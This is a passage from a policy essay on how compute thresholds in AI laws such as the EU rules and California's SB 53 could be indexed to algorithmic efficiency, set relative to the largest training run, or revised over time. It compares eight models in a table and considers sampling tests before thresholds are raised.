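A law could also revise its threshold automatically. To keep covering models as capable as GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, the European law could lower its line each year by the estimated gain in algorithmic efficiency. With a threefold gain, the line after t years would be

10^25 / 3^t

The table applies this formula to eight models. It compares each model's compute with the threshold on its release date, because an old model doesn't benefit from methods discovered later. The compute figures are estimates, mostly from the formula for training compute.

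| Model | Released | Training compute | Indexed line at release | Fixed line of 10^25 | Indexed line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 | Covered | Covered |
| Falcon 180B | September 2023 | 3.8 × 10^24 | 5.8 × 10^24 | Not covered | Not covered |
| Llama 3 8B | April 2024 | 7 × 10^23 | 3.0 × 10^24 | Not covered | Not covered |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.3 × 10^24 | Covered | Covered |
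| phi-4 | December 2024 | 8 × 10^23 | 1.5 × 10^24 | Not covered | Not covered |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^24 | Not covered | Covered |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 7.7 × 10^23 | Not covered | Covered |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 7.7 × 10^23 | Covered | Covered |

Indexing the threshold adds DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 to the models it covers. V3 outperformed the original GPT-4, so a rule meant for models of that ability should cover it. Indexing also correctly leaves out Falcon, which used slightly more compute than V3 but was much weaker.

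The result depends heavily on the assumed efficiency gain. Ho and colleagues' 95% interval for language models runs from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. At 1.8, the threshold in December 2024 would have been 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and V3 would have fallen below it. At 5.3, it would have been 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP, low enough to cover phi-4 as well. Companies would have a strong interest in who produces the estimate, and they hold most of the data. An adjustment for average efficiency also can't account for what a model such as phi-4 gains from a stronger teacher model.

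An indexed threshold eventually covers almost everyone. By December 2026, the threefold version would have fallen to about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, which costs roughly $230,000 at the rental price assumed earlier, an amount many universities could afford. Whether they should have to file a report depends on whether a model with GPT-4's abilities is still a concern, which the formula doesn't measure.

### A line relative to the largest model

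A regulator that mainly wants to examine new abilities could set the line at a tenth of the largest training run so far. If Grok 4 was the largest in July 2025, the line would have been 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and Grok 4 would have been the only model in the table to exceed it. The indexed line was about 65 times lower on that date.

Kumar and Manning forecast that a threshold set relative to the largest training run would keep the regulator's workload steady, while the number of new models crossing a fixed threshold would grow every year. Their median forecast was that 14 to 16 new models a year would fall within a factor of ten of the largest run from 2025 to 2028.

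But a developer couldn't be sure before training whether its model would be covered, since a competitor might finish a bigger one first. If someone trained a model with 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the line would jump to 5 × 10^26. Previously covered models below that, including others from the same company, would no longer be covered, even though they were no safer than before. The regulator would also need to know the size of the largest run, which its owner may prefer to keep secret. And a relative line would miss the efficiently trained leading models that McCandlish described, perhaps by a wider margin than a fixed line at 10^26.

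### Pressure to raise the line and to lower it

Companies usually want a higher threshold as more models approach it. Orrick warns that SB 53 could cover more developers as compute grows. While drafting SB 53, legislators raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* also raises concerns about the cost of complying with different definitions in every state. Michigan's House Bill 4668, for example, has no compute threshold and would cover any company that had spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. California, New York and Illinois already have frontier AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), so a state that changes its threshold alone may create extra compliance work even if the new threshold is better.

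Better algorithms and incidents create pressure to lower a threshold. SB 53 acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may eventually pose a significant catastrophic risk and require more legislation. After the Hugging Face attack, even OpenAI wanted a stronger law. But public concern may fade, while companies will always want lower costs, so the threshold may tend to rise over several revisions.

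Much of this conflict comes from attaching every duty to one threshold. If 306 models crossed 10^25 FLOP, the highest count in Kumar and Manning's range, a $100,000 report on each would cost about $31 million in total. Testing them all would cost $306 million at the $1 million per test assumed earlier. A government could keep a low threshold for reports and a higher one for tests, and revise them separately. It could then exempt small models from testing and still collect information about them.

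### Preventing revision from becoming an escape

A company that can't keep its model below a threshold may be able to get the threshold raised. The risk is greatest when officials revise the threshold just as a valuable model is about to cross it, or when a company can revise its own rule, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause. Fixed revision dates would help. A law could also hold developers to the duties that applied when a model's training began, even if the threshold later rises, unless they show that the model is harmless.

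Loosening a rule could require more steps than tightening it. Quick tightening worked well for the Montreal Protocol, but it would be riskier for AI, because an official could use it to burden companies for political reasons. A similar worry has come up over the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would create federal safety duties much like those in SB 53. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Mowshowitz describes an early critic's objection that the regulator could threaten developers who publish their models openly by moving the thresholds. He replies that no law can deal with catastrophic risks while promising never to restrict such models.

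Limiting how much the regulator can change a threshold on its own would answer part of the objection. For example, the regulator might be allowed to lower a threshold by at most a factor of three a year, roughly the pace of algorithmic progress, and need the legislature's approval for anything larger. The regulator would still need a separate emergency power to deal with a single dangerous model.

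Before raising a threshold, the regulator could test some of the models that the change would exempt. The sample has to be fairly large. If the regulator tests 20 models and finds none dangerous, it can be 95% confident only that no more than about 14% of the exempted group is dangerous. It would need to test about 60 and find none dangerous to lower that limit to 5%. This assumes that the tests never miss a dangerous model and that the regulator, not the developers, chooses which models to test.
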